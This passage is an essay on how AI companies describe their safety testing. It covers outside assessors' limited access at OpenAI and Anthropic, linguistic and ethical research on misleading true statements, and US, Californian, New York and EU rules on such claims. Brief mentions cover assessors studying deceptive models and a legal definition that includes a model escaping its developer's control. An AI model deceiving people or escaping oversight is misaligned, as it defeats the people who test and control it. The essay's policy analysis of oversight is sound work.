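The arrangement so far falls short of employee-like access. Transluce itself wrote that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees message one another. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation, so an employee with a serious complaint may well decide to say nothing.

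thezvi is glad that the assessments are happening and considers the partners credible, but he doesn't think they fulfil the pledge. His most important objection is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could do excellent research on deceptive models without ever learning whether a launch had gone ahead with half its tests unfinished.

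Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn, called Altman's September promise "just an awkward overpromise" and said the company was quietly abandoning it. He had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knows how such work is done, but he is also in a dispute with OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what assessors can examine. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI.

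OpenAI responds that there are no established standards for embedded assessments and that this is a first phase. A spokeswoman, Gaby Raila, said the company expected "to deepen these relationships over time". OpenAI also says that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that assessors would get deep access to "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow their pilot with about eight weeks of broader work in early 2027, which will be an early sign of whether access is growing.

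Even with employee-like access, outside testers need enough time on site. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack first had two days on site and eventually six, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

Anthropic has promised more access but chose an evaluator with a more obvious conflict of interest. NPR reported that in mid-September Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose embedded evaluators are to have employee-like access. Accenture also helps another part of Anthropic promote its AI tools to businesses, so a critical report could hurt sales of those tools. The companies' press releases did not address this, and Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment.

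## What does "rigorously tested" promise a reader?

People who read in a launch post that a company "rigorously tested" its model usually know nothing about access windows, checkpoints or approval terms, so they have to guess what the phrase means. They can reasonably conclude that the company seriously tried to find problems in this model or a very similar one. They have little reason to conclude that the testing took months, and even less to conclude that outsiders did it. The phrase "most rigorous to date" is more definite, because it implies that the company's testing has not, on the whole, become less careful.

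### How readers fill in the gaps

Philosophers call this kind of conclusion an implicature, something a speaker gets across without literally saying it. H. P. Grice was the first to study such cases systematically, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*. In one of its examples, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies, "I have to work." Alan will understand that she isn't going, although she hasn't said so.

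Grice's explanation, published in 1975, is that people in a conversation normally cooperate and expect others to do the same. He described cooperation with four maxims:

- Quality: say only what you believe and have grounds for.
- Quantity: be as informative as the conversation requires.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Alan relies on relevance, because Barb's answer would be beside the point unless work kept her from the party. Quantity explains why "Some athletes smoke" usually suggests that not all do, since a speaker who knew that all athletes smoked would normally have said so. In Grice's best-known case, a teacher writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job and praises only his English and his regular attendance at tutorials. The reader concludes that the student is a poor candidate.

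Critics of Grice have raised two objections that matter for launch posts. The first is that people in a conversation often want different things. Suppose a prosecutor asks a defendant whether he was in the bank on the day of the robbery, and he answers, "I took my mother to the hospital that day." The prosecutor would be foolish to assume that the defendant is being helpful, but everyone in court knows what he wants them to believe. A company with a product to sell is somewhere between Barb and the defendant.

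The other objection is that Grice's reasoning would justify too many conclusions. Someone who says "Some athletes smoke" could have said that 13% of them do, but nobody concludes from the omission that this figure is wrong. Similarly, OpenAI mentioned no outside testers in its two paragraphs on the safety of o3. A reader who applied the maxim of Quantity strictly would conclude that there were none, although five outside organisations had access to the models. Grice's maxims can therefore show that a conclusion would be reasonable, but only evidence about actual readers can show that they draw it.

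### What readers can infer from each phrase

OpenAI described GPT-5 as "rigorously tested". For this to be relevant in an announcement, the company must have tested GPT-5, or something close to it, for dangers its readers would care about. To be rigorous, the tests must have had a fair chance of finding a problem, so the testers must have had time to finish the important ones and look at the results. The word doesn't specify how long that took, because it describes how strictly people work, and a rigorous exam can last three hours. It is also a weak guide to independence, since a company can test its own product strictly.

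"Extensive red-teaming" is more about quantity. Readers can infer that people or programs tried many attacks, probably of several kinds. If people did the work by hand, it presumably took a while, but programs can make thousands of attempts over a weekend. Red-teamers may not have measured what the model can do with its refusals removed, so the phrase covers less than readers may think. Employees also do this work, though some readers may picture outsiders because the name suggests an opposing side.

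OpenAI's claim to have run its "most rigorous safety program to date" is a comparison with its own earlier programs. Readers judge rigor by their own standards, and most would probably consider how much time testers had and the difficulty and range of the tests. They would conclude that testers had about as much time as before, or that something else made up for having less. The phrase gives them much less reason to think that outsiders played a larger part.

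The o3 announcement came five days after the Financial Times report, which strengthens the inference about testing time. Readers who had seen the report would naturally take "our most rigorous safety program to date" as a denial of it, much as Alan takes Barb's remark about work as an answer to his question. Other readers had less reason to think about time.

### Adding a sentence to the o3 announcement

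The cancellation test is one way to separate what people say from what they merely imply. Speakers can withdraw a conversational implicature without contradicting themselves. "Some athletes smoke. Indeed, all do" is consistent, and Barb could have added, "But I might be able to leave early." But someone who asserts that the queen is "English and therefore brave" can't take back the connection between the two, because it is part of the meaning of "therefore".

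Here is the test applied to o3, with a second sentence based on METR's work:

> We stress tested both models with our most rigorous safety program to date. One outside tester had 15 days, with simple setups.

These sentences don't contradict each other, but they sound slightly odd together because readers will wonder why the company has undercut its own boast. The oddness would mostly disappear if OpenAI explained that its own staff had tested the models for much longer, but it has not said whether they did.

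Other additions would undermine the claim more. The additions in the table are invented, except for the sentence about METR, and the verdicts are judgements about ordinary English that some readers may not share.

| Sentence added to the claim about o3 | Result |
|---|---|
| "One outside tester had 15 days, with simple setups." | Stands, slightly odd |
| "No outside organisation tested either model." | Stands, though some readers would be surprised |
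| "We did not test for every serious risk." | Stands |
| "Our testers had much less time than with earlier models." | Odd, unless the company explains what made up for it |
| "Our testers did not have time to finish the most important tests." | Very odd, and hard to explain away |
| "We tested GPT-4 more rigorously." | A contradiction if "safety program" means tests, and otherwise very odd |
| "We did not test either model." | A contradiction |

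Readers can most safely conclude that OpenAI tested both models and considered the testing at least as rigorous as any it had done before. They can infer almost as safely that the testers were able to finish their most important work. They can reasonably, but less safely, infer that the testers had about as much time as before, since better methods might make up for lost days. Readers have very little basis for concluding that the tests took any particular number of weeks, that outsiders did much of the work, that every tester had the final version, or that the tests covered every serious risk.

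A claim that passes the test can still mislead. Barb's answer passes too, but if she had known she was going to the party, Alan could reasonably complain that she had misled him. The test shows only that she did not literally say she was staying at home.

OpenAI did not put the extra sentence in its launch post. It gave the 15 days in the system card and linked to METR's own report, which contained the information about simple setups. Readers of the launch post had to follow both links to find these qualifications.

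### Lying, misleading and not checking

In a talk about statistics, *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, the philosopher Jennifer Saul (2021) roughly defines lying as knowingly saying something false in order to deceive. Someone who deliberately misleads says something true, intending it to give the audience a false belief. Her invented example of a lie is "I'm an expert on statistics." The misleading version is "I've appeared on a United Nations Statistical Commission Panel", which she could truthfully have said.

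Saul had defined lying more exactly in a 2012 book, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said* discusses. Figures of speech and slips of the tongue aside, people lie if they say something they think is false when they believe they are vouching for its truth. This definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. A frightened witness may deny having seen a murder even though everyone knows a security camera filmed him watching it. Saul thinks many people would still call his denial a lie.

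A company presumably vouches for the factual claims in its announcements, so whether the o3 sentence was a lie depends on what OpenAI said and what it believed. Saul's account of incomplete sentences helps here. In one of her cases, a nurse holds up a bottle of heart medicine and asks whether a patient called Dave has had enough. A colleague who wants Dave to die answers, "Dave's had enough," which could mean enough heart medicine or enough of what was in that bottle. On Saul's account, the colleague lies only if he believes his answer is false on every acceptable way of completing it.

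"Most rigorous" is arguably incomplete in a similar way, because a program can be rigorous in its length, its difficulty or its range. In that case, OpenAI lied only if it believed that the o3 program fell short of an earlier one on every acceptable way of completing the phrase. There is no evidence that it believed this, and it had good grounds to think that some of the tests were harder than before. But Saul's reviewer asks what makes a completion acceptable, and there are fewer acceptable completions if "safety program" can only mean a program of tests.

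Showing that OpenAI deliberately misled readers would require evidence that it wanted them to believe something it knew was false. The company knew that testing time was in dispute, because it had just defended itself on that point. But it may sincerely have thought that automation made up for the lost days. Even then, its claim could have left readers with a false belief.

In *Just go ahead and lie* (2012), Saul argues that misleading people is not morally better than lying to them if everything else is equal, except in certain very special contexts. She acknowledges in *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said* that many people find it natural to think misleading is better. One of the better arguments for that view comes from Jonathan Adler's reading of Kant. Adler argues that a liar is fully responsible for the listener's false belief, while someone who misleads shares the responsibility with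 a listener who chose to draw the inference.

Saul replies by comparing two mugging victims, one who keeps to safe areas and one who walks through a dangerous part of town with a full wallet in plain view. The second victim helped bring about the crime, but the mugger is no less guilty. The reviewer finds this comparison unsettling, because a listener has to form the false belief, while a victim needn't do anything to be mugged. That is a fair point about the analogy, but it helps companies very little, because a reader who assumes that a company is trying to be informative is hardly reckless.

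*Liar!* (Webber, 2013) defends the usual ranking for a different reason. Someone caught lying loses credibility in everything, while someone caught misleading loses it only for what they imply. Other people can still rely on what the misleader states outright, so they can ask a plain question. In Webber's example, a television interview, Jeremy Paxman asked the British politician Michael Howard the same yes-or-no question twelve times within two minutes. Howard never gave a straight answer, which made it obvious that he was avoiding the question but arguably also showed that he wouldn't tell an outright lie.

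Rees (2014), in *Better lie!*, draws the opposite conclusion from people's trust in one another. A misleading speaker relies on listeners both to believe his words and to work out what he seems to mean, so he exploits more of their goodwill than a liar does. Ordinary people seem to side with Webber when they are the ones deceiving. *Is lying morally different from misleading?* reports an experiment in which a clear majority said they would rather mislead than lie if they had to deceive someone.

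Webber's practical advice is probably more useful to readers of launch posts than the moral ranking. When a company calls its testing rigorous, readers can ask how many days the testers had. A company that values its credibility will either answer or visibly avoid the question.

Webber also discusses people who assert things without believing them either true or false, and who hide this indifference. Following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, he calls this "bullshit" and ranks it worse than misleading but better than lying. It could easily appear in a launch post, where a copywriter might add "most rigorous to date" because it sounds right, without anyone comparing the new tests with the old ones. There is no evidence that this happened with o3, but critics who ask only whether the company lied overlook the possibility.

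### When does leaving something out deceive?

A launch post leaves out almost everything about a model's development, so an omission isn't deceptive merely because the missing fact is interesting. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes staying silent from paltering, which is using true statements to mislead. Its example is a used car that has twice failed to start in the past year. The seller lies by omission by not correcting a buyer who assumes the car has had no mechanical problems. The seller palters if the buyer asks about problems and the seller answers that the car started without trouble last week at −5 degrees Fahrenheit.

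A company deceives readers by omission when it knows its launch post will give them a false belief about something that matters to them, and leaves out the fact that would correct it. Suppose a company gave independent experts only four days but announced "ten weeks of testing, including work by independent experts." If it joined the two facts to make the outside testing look longer, it would be paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

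OpenAI left METR's 15 days out of the o3 post, but this is a milder case. METR was only one of several testers, OpenAI gave no other figure suggesting that METR had longer, and the number was in the system card. It would be more serious if OpenAI had known that its testing overall was less thorough than before and left that out, because "most rigorous" suggests the opposite. Some of the newspaper's sources thought the testing was less thorough, but nobody has shown that OpenAI agreed.

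Omissions in launch posts are easier to miss than the one in the teacher's letter about the philosophy student. Readers know that reference letters normally discuss a candidate's ability, so they notice when one doesn't. Launch posts rarely state how long outside testers had, so readers learn nothing when a post leaves it out.

### Do true statements really mislead people?

Rogers and colleagues tested this with money at stake. In one experiment, 80 students negotiated face to face to sell an imaginary piece of land, which was worth much more if the buyer planned to use it commercially. The students earned 50 cents for every million dollars above a minimum price. The buyers were secretly working for the researchers, who prompted the students to ask whether the buyer planned to develop the land commercially, which he did.

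Some buyers told the truth. Others lied and said they would build homes. A third group misled with true statements such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price sellers would accept | Honesty rating after sellers learned the truth (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
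| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The true but misleading answer worked almost as well as the lie, with no statistically significant difference between the two on any of these measures. The sellers trusted the deceptive buyers about as much as the honest ones until they learned the truth, and then their trust fell sharply.

People seem to judge their own paltering more kindly than others do. In a separate online experiment, 258 people imagined themselves as the seller or the buyer of a used car with engine trouble that the seller had concealed by paltering. Those in the seller's role rated the seller's ethics 3.4 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.5 from those in the buyer's role. In another experiment with 98 pairs of negotiators, buyers whom the researchers had told to palter rated their own honesty 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers rated it 2.8.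 A company's staff may therefore sincerely think that an accurate sentence is also fair.

Many people also prefer paltering to lying when paltering pays less. Rogers and colleagues offered 550 online participants a chance of a one-dollar bonus for selling an imaginary car. Telling the truth gave them a 30% chance of a sale. In half the conditions, the alternative was an outright lie with an 80% chance, and in the other half it was a palter with a 60% chance. Of the participants offered the palter, 71% chose it, compared with only 55% of those offered the lie.

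The paper also includes a survey of 184 executives, of whom 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations and 21% said they lied outright that often. The survey calls for caution because other researchers have accused one of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of her four co-authors say she helped collect the data for this survey but not for any of the experiments, and the fourth says he doesn't know. One co-author has posted the survey data online.

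These experiments are good evidence that true statements can create false beliefs, but they are only indirect evidence about launch posts. The buyers' answers concerned a definite fact, and the researchers had designed them to deceive. "Rigorous" is vaguer, and whoever wrote it may not have meant to mislead readers. Readers of a launch post also usually haven't asked a direct question, as the sellers had. A vague word of praise probably shifts beliefs less than the buyers' answers did.

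### The case for the companies

The best defence of these phrases is that everyone knows a launch post is partly an advertisement, so readers discount words like "rigorous" and can't be misled by them. Grice's critics partly support this, because his maxims are a poor guide when speaker and listener have opposed interests. A careful reader has little reason to take a company's praise of itself at face value.

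That is probably right about "rigorous" and "extensive" on their own, but it is less convincing for "most rigorous to date", which sounds like the result of a comparison. The sellers in the land experiment knew the buyer wanted a low price and that their own bonus depended on a high one, yet they still drew the conclusion he wanted from a true statement about his past. People who are wary of boasting may still trust statements that sound factual.

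To discount the phrase, readers also need to know by how much. A regular reader of launch posts may learn that "rigorous" can mean six days of outside testing, but most people have nothing to compare it with. And if the defence is completely right, the phrase doesn't reassure readers either, so a company can't rely on it as evidence of its care.

A defender can also correctly point out that "to date" compares OpenAI only with its own past. OpenAI did not claim to have tested more than Google or Anthropic, or to have tested enough, and readers who infer otherwise are at fault. But the person who told the Financial Times that testing used to be "more thorough" was also comparing OpenAI with its own past, so critics dispute the claim even when it is read narrowly.

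The system card is a stronger point in OpenAI's favour. OpenAI linked to it in the same paragraph as the claim, and anyone who opened it could learn which outside organisations had access, what they found and how long METR's work took. OpenAI published the 15-day figure on the day of the launch, so it probably wasn't trying to hide it. The system card gives readers who follow the link much of the information that the extra sentence would have given them.

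But OpenAI said the link led to "the detailed results from these evaluations", so readers had no reason to expect a caveat there about testing time. The card also gives a duration only for METR's work, so readers can't tell from it whether the whole program was the most rigorous so far.

Finally, a launch post can't hold every detail, but the most useful facts about testing are short. Grice's maxims ask speakers to be brief as well as informative, which supports leaving out details such as a full list of checkpoints. But "METR, an outside tester, worked on earlier versions for 15 days" takes only eleven words. OpenAI had room in the o3 post's footnotes to explain how it stopped the model from looking up benchmark answers online, and it updated two benchmark results on launch day because a system prompt had changed.

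### Different readers need different answers

Words that are precise enough for one purpose can be too loose for another. A minute's delay hardly matters at dinner but matters a great deal in an Olympic swimming final. Users, business customers, journalists and legislators similarly need different things from "rigorously tested".

Most users want to know whether they can reasonably use the product. For them, it is nearly enough to know that the company made a serious attempt to find dangers and judged the model fit to release, which are the safest inferences from "rigorously tested". If both are true, the exact number of days spent testing is unlikely to change what these users do. They are also the least likely to open a system card, so the launch post itself has to be accurate on both points.

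Business customers have more at stake, particularly if they plan to give a model access to their own systems. They need to know whether anyone tested it with similar tools and permissions, which they can't infer from any of the three phrases. Many have staff who can read the system card and enough bargaining power to question the developer, so they can protect themselves fairly well if they don't treat "rigorous" as an answer.

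Journalists repeat these phrases to people who may never see the original. If a news story quotes "most rigorous safety program to date" without mentioning the system card, its readers won't learn about the qualifications there. But journalists can also ask for a number, as Paxman did. If they ask how many days the testing took and the company only repeats that it was rigorous, that evasion is worth reporting.

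Legislators have the most reason to read testing claims precisely, because they have to decide whether companies' voluntary testing is good enough or the law should require more. They need to compare companies, so a company's comparison with its own past is of little use to them. They also need to know how long the testing lasted and how independent the testers were, which are the hardest details to infer reliably from launch posts. A legislator who took "rigorously tested" to mean weeks of work by outsiders might see no need for a rule on outside testers' access.

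Legislators can, however, ask companies direct questions, and the standard of honesty is higher for the answers. In their last experiment, Rogers and colleagues had 255 people imagine that they had paltered about a car's engine, either in answer to a direct question or unprompted. Those who imagined being asked rated themselves as less ethical, at 2.7 out of 7 compared with 3.4 for the others.

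## What must a company be able to show behind such a claim?

A company needs fairly little evidence to defend "extensively tested", and much more to defend "our most rigorous safety program to date". American consumer law requires an advertiser to have evidence for a factual claim before publishing it, and a comparison is usually a factual claim. None of the American rules discussed here sets a minimum length for safety testing. The European Union's voluntary code of practice mentions 20 business days, but only as an example.

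No court or regulator appears to have decided whether any phrase in these launch posts is misleading, so applying the general rules to them involves some guesswork.

### How the FTC would read "extensively tested"

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main US law against deceptive advertising. Under its policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is "material", meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the claim deceived anyone. The FTC (2016) was still using this test more than thirty years later.

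The FTC judges an advertisement by the overall impression it makes, so an ad can be deceptive even if every sentence in it is accurate. If reasonable consumers could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The false reading only has to mislead a significant minority of consumers. This standard is much stricter than Saul's account of lying because it doesn't depend on what the company believed.

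Suppose a company writes in a launch post, "We extensively tested this model for safety." The FTC would first determine what the sentence claims, both expressly and by implication. The express claim is that the company did a lot of safety testing. Some readers might also infer that the tests lasted months or that outsiders ran them. The FTC can sometimes establish such implied claims from the advertisement alone, for example from which phrases appear side by side. Otherwise, it needs outside evidence that reasonable consumers read the advertisement that way. It would probably need a consumer survey here, because the sentence mentions neither time nor outsiders.

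The company would then argue that "extensively" is puffery. The FTC generally doesn't pursue obvious exaggerations that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, and a vague adverb of praise could well qualify. But a company that had advertised a television antenna as an "electronic miracle" lost with this defence, because the phrase appeared among grossly exaggerated claims and made them more believable. The defence also covers only the adverb, so a company that had run no real tests could not excuse the word "tested" as puffery.

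A caveat in a long, technical system card is a weak remedy for a misleading launch post. Pointing to the details in the card would help the company somewhat, because the FTC considers whether consumers could find the missing information elsewhere. But the FTC also considers how conspicuous a qualification is, and accurate text may not correct a false headline if people read only the headline.

The FTC would probably find materiality the easiest condition to meet, because it presumes that express claims and safety claims matter to consumers. The company could object that nobody chooses a chatbot because of a sentence about testing, but it would then have to explain why it included that sentence in its announcement.

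"Extensively tested" is probably a lawful claim for any company with a serious testing program. The phrase becomes riskier if the company knows that important tests were unfinished, or if the surrounding text suggests something specific, such as months of work by independent experts.

The FTC is also more hesitant to bring deception cases over products that are cheap, often bought and easy for customers to judge, because their sellers have little to gain from deception. A chatbot subscription may be cheap and often bought, but customers can't tell from using a chatbot how well the company tested whether it would help with biological weapons.

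### Evidence the company must already have

The FTC (1984) requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before they publish it. If an advertisement refers to evidence, with words like "tests prove", the company must have at least as much evidence as the advertisement states or implies. The FTC has issued enough orders over such references to fill a law article, Preston's *Description and Analysis of FTC Order Provisions Resulting From References in Advertising*, which has separate chapters on misrepresented proof and misrepresented evidence.

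Under this rule, even a true claim can be unlawful. Suppose a copywriter adds "most rigorous to date" without checking, and an audit a year later finds that the phrase was correct. The company would still have broken the rule, because it had no comparison when it published the phrase. The FTC can consider later evidence when deciding whether to bring a case, and might well decide not to, but the audit would not remove the company's liability.

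For o3, OpenAI would therefore have needed to compare its testing with that of GPT-4 and o1 by 16 April 2025. It could have listed the tests, versions and working hours for each model, and explained how it weighed harder tests against less time. OpenAI may have done this internally, but it has not published a comparison. The simulated networks and the large number of automated attempts would count in its favour, and the accounts of testers who remembered "more thorough" testing would count against it.

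Where an advertisement doesn't indicate how much evidence the company has, the FTC weighs six factors:

- the type of claim
- the product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of obtaining evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

A company should expect a fairly high standard of evidence, because a false claim about testing for weapons or hacking risks could have very serious consequences and test records are cheap to keep. The last factor might also let a lawyer cite voluntary standards such as AEF-1, which treats 20 business days as often necessary for an outside evaluation. The company could reply that AEF-1 covers only outside evaluations and that its own staff had been testing for months.

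The table applies these rules to phrases from OpenAI's documents. The verdicts are estimates.

| Phrase | Probable status | Evidence to hold before publication |
|---|---|---|
| "extensive safety evaluations" (GPT-4.5) | Mostly puffery, with a small factual core | Records of substantial testing |
| "rigorously tested" (GPT-5) | Mostly puffery, with a larger factual core | Signs that the tests worked and that staff finished the important ones |
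| "most rigorous safety program to date" (o3) | Probably factual | A comparison with earlier programs |
| "5,000 hours of red-teaming" (GPT-5) | Factual | Time records, including the partners' |
| "multiple weeks" (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Factual but loose | Dated logs covering at least two weeks |
| "does not cross the Cyber Critical threshold" (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Factual, or an opinion that implies facts | Test results and the reasoning that led from them to the conclusion |

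An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers, and Axios reported that the inquiry had been under way for weeks. It isn't publicly known whether the FTC has asked for the evidence behind any claim about testing. Such a request would normally be confidential, because in 1984 the agency replaced publicly announced rounds of demands to whole industries with confidential requests to individual companies. It expected to rarely make such investigations public before they were complete.

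### What investors could object to

Claims about testing carry more legal risk once a company sells shares to the public. In the United States, the company has to file a registration statement describing its business, and investors can sue over a false or misleading statement in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time.

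Suppose an AI company wrote in its registration statement, "We believe our models undergo rigorous safety testing." The words "we believe" would make this an opinion, and the US Supreme Court considered misleading opinions in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had told investors it believed its contracts were legal. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out wrong. But it can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. For example, if a company says it believes its conduct is lawful, investors will expect it to have consulted a lawyer.

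Investors who read that a company believes its testing is rigorous will expect someone to have checked how the testing went. If the executives never asked, or if the head of testing told them that the most important tests were unfinished, the statement could be misleading even if the executives believed it.

A few unhappy testers would probably not be enough. The Court said that investors know opinions often rest on conflicting evidence, and that a company needn't mention every doubt, such as one junior lawyer's disagreement. Eight people complained to the Financial Times, and OpenAI knew about the complaints because it replied to them. But a court would want to know how much of the testing those eight people had seen and whether senior staff shared their view.

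In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Court decided that the main rule against securities fraud lets investors sue over half-truths but not over pure silence. A Macquarie subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil, and investors complained that Macquarie had not warned them about new international rules restricting the fuel. The Court compared pure silence to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to telling them only that he had dessert.

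A company that never mentions outside testers in its launch posts has made an omission. If it announces "ten weeks of testing, including work by independent experts" when the experts had four days, it has told a half-truth. OpenAI's sentence about o3 would be a half-truth at best if the company knew that its testing had become less thorough, which nobody has shown. *Macquarie* doesn't protect every omission, because investors can sue if a registration statement leaves out facts that the law requires it to contain.

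An investor would have a harder case over a launch post than over a registration statement, because for most statements outside a registration statement, investors have to show that the company knew it was misleading them or was reckless about it. Judges in investors' suits also often dismiss general praise as puffery. But a company that has repeatedly called its testing rigorous in launch posts may be tempted to do the same in its registration statement, where it needs to be much more careful.

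The two decisions also give companies a reason to say less about testing. That may make their claims more accurate, but readers won't learn much about the tests if companies stop describing them.

### California and New York

California has partly dealt with this problem by requiring companies to publish a report. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the first US law on frontier AI safety. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

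Before or when such a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A system card can serve as this report. The Act doesn't define "extent". A company might comply by naming its outside testers, although a natural reading would include roughly how much work they did.

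SB 53 also prohibits any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a frontier model or about a company's "management of catastrophic risk". For the larger companies, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The Act doesn't limit the ban to any kind of document, so it applies to launch posts as well as official reports. But a company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. If a copywriter added "most rigorous to date" without checking, the claim might have been made in good faith but still be unreasonable.

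The definition of catastrophic risk does not cover many ordinary safety claims. It requires a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

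OpenAI's sentence about "rigorous internal and external testing" of GPT-6 Astra concerned protections against people who misuse the model for hacking, while the Act covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without real human oversight. OpenAI could therefore argue that the sentence is outside the ban. California could answer that a hacker may start an attack and leave the rest to the model. The statement that GPT-5.6 Sol "does not cross the Cyber Critical threshold" falls more clearly within the Act because it is about OpenAI's own framework. The o3 announcement predates the Act by more than eight months.

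Only California's attorney general can seek a penalty, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face a penalty. A California Assembly analysis shows that legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith defence while revising the bill.

The Act's protections for employees may matter more than the fine. A company can't use a contract to stop employees who assess or manage serious safety risks from reporting a violation to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe it occurred. An employee who thought a launch post misrepresented the testing of a dangerous capability could therefore go to the state instead of the press. The protection covers employees, so it probably wouldn't help an outside tester who had signed a non-disclosure agreement.

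New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late for any of the launches in 2026. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 barred large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements in or about their safety documents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

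### What the European code means by "rigorous"

Independent experts wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help companies comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta declined. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test frontier models.

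The code comes closer than the American rules to defining rigorous testing. Signatories promise to evaluate their models with "high scientific and technical rigour", which requires that a test measure what it is supposed to measure, that its results hold outside the test, and that other people be able to reproduce them. Testers must also try at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it would. A well-prepared company could meet these requirements in a short time, but a claim of "5,000 hours" would not be enough on its own.

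The code requires signatories to give evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. It adds, as an example, that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and methods of evaluation. This is not a strict minimum, and a team that already has a suitable set of tests may need less. Outside evaluators are also entitled to adequate time. SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, a fifth of the period in the example. A signatory that gave an evaluator so little time would need a good explanation.

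The code's other mention of 20 business days concerns the search for outside evaluators. Signatories promise to have independent outside evaluators test a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they can't find anyone qualified. To show that they searched early enough, they could keep a public call for evaluators open for 20 business days. Companies that sign the code thus promise more than the AI Act requires.

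The code does not define "appropriate" access, as Charnock and colleagues point out, so a company that showed outsiders very little could argue that it had kept its promise.

The code could affect how people read launch posts, even though it doesn't regulate their wording. A company that has signed up to the code's definition of rigour would find it harder to claim that "rigorous" has no particular meaning.

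### Allegations about GPT-4o in court

OpenAI's week of testing GPT-4o for catastrophic risks has become an issue in several lawsuits. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had taken his own life after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They alleged that OpenAI had compressed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch GPT-4o before a Google event, and that Altman had overruled staff who wanted more time.

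OpenAI denied causing Adam's death in a court filing that November. It argued that he had used ChatGPT in ways its terms prohibited, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. This defence mainly concerns the cause of his death. On the testing, OpenAI had told The Washington Post in 2024 that it "didn't cut corners".

Fortune (2026) reported that Florida made the same allegation on 1 June 2026 in a lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, which its attorney general called the first such suit against them by a state. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI did "a one-week evaluation" and that Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who asked for more time. The complaint also quotes an admission by OpenAI's own team about the rushed timing. Florida's demands include damages,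 restitution and civil penalties, according to State AG Report.

A member of the OpenAI team that ran the tests confirmed that they took a week. The allegation that Altman overruled safety staff is unproven. But the same team member said in the Post's article, which the Sun Journal reprinted, that top executives fully supported his team. Both accounts could be true if the people who wanted more time worked elsewhere in the company.

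The Raines also face a problem with causation. The one-week protocol tested for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, while their case is about a vulnerable teenager's long private conversations with the model. Another month of those tests would probably not have revealed how the model would behave with him. The family would need to show that OpenAI also cut short tests that might have revealed this, or that it would have added such tests with more time.

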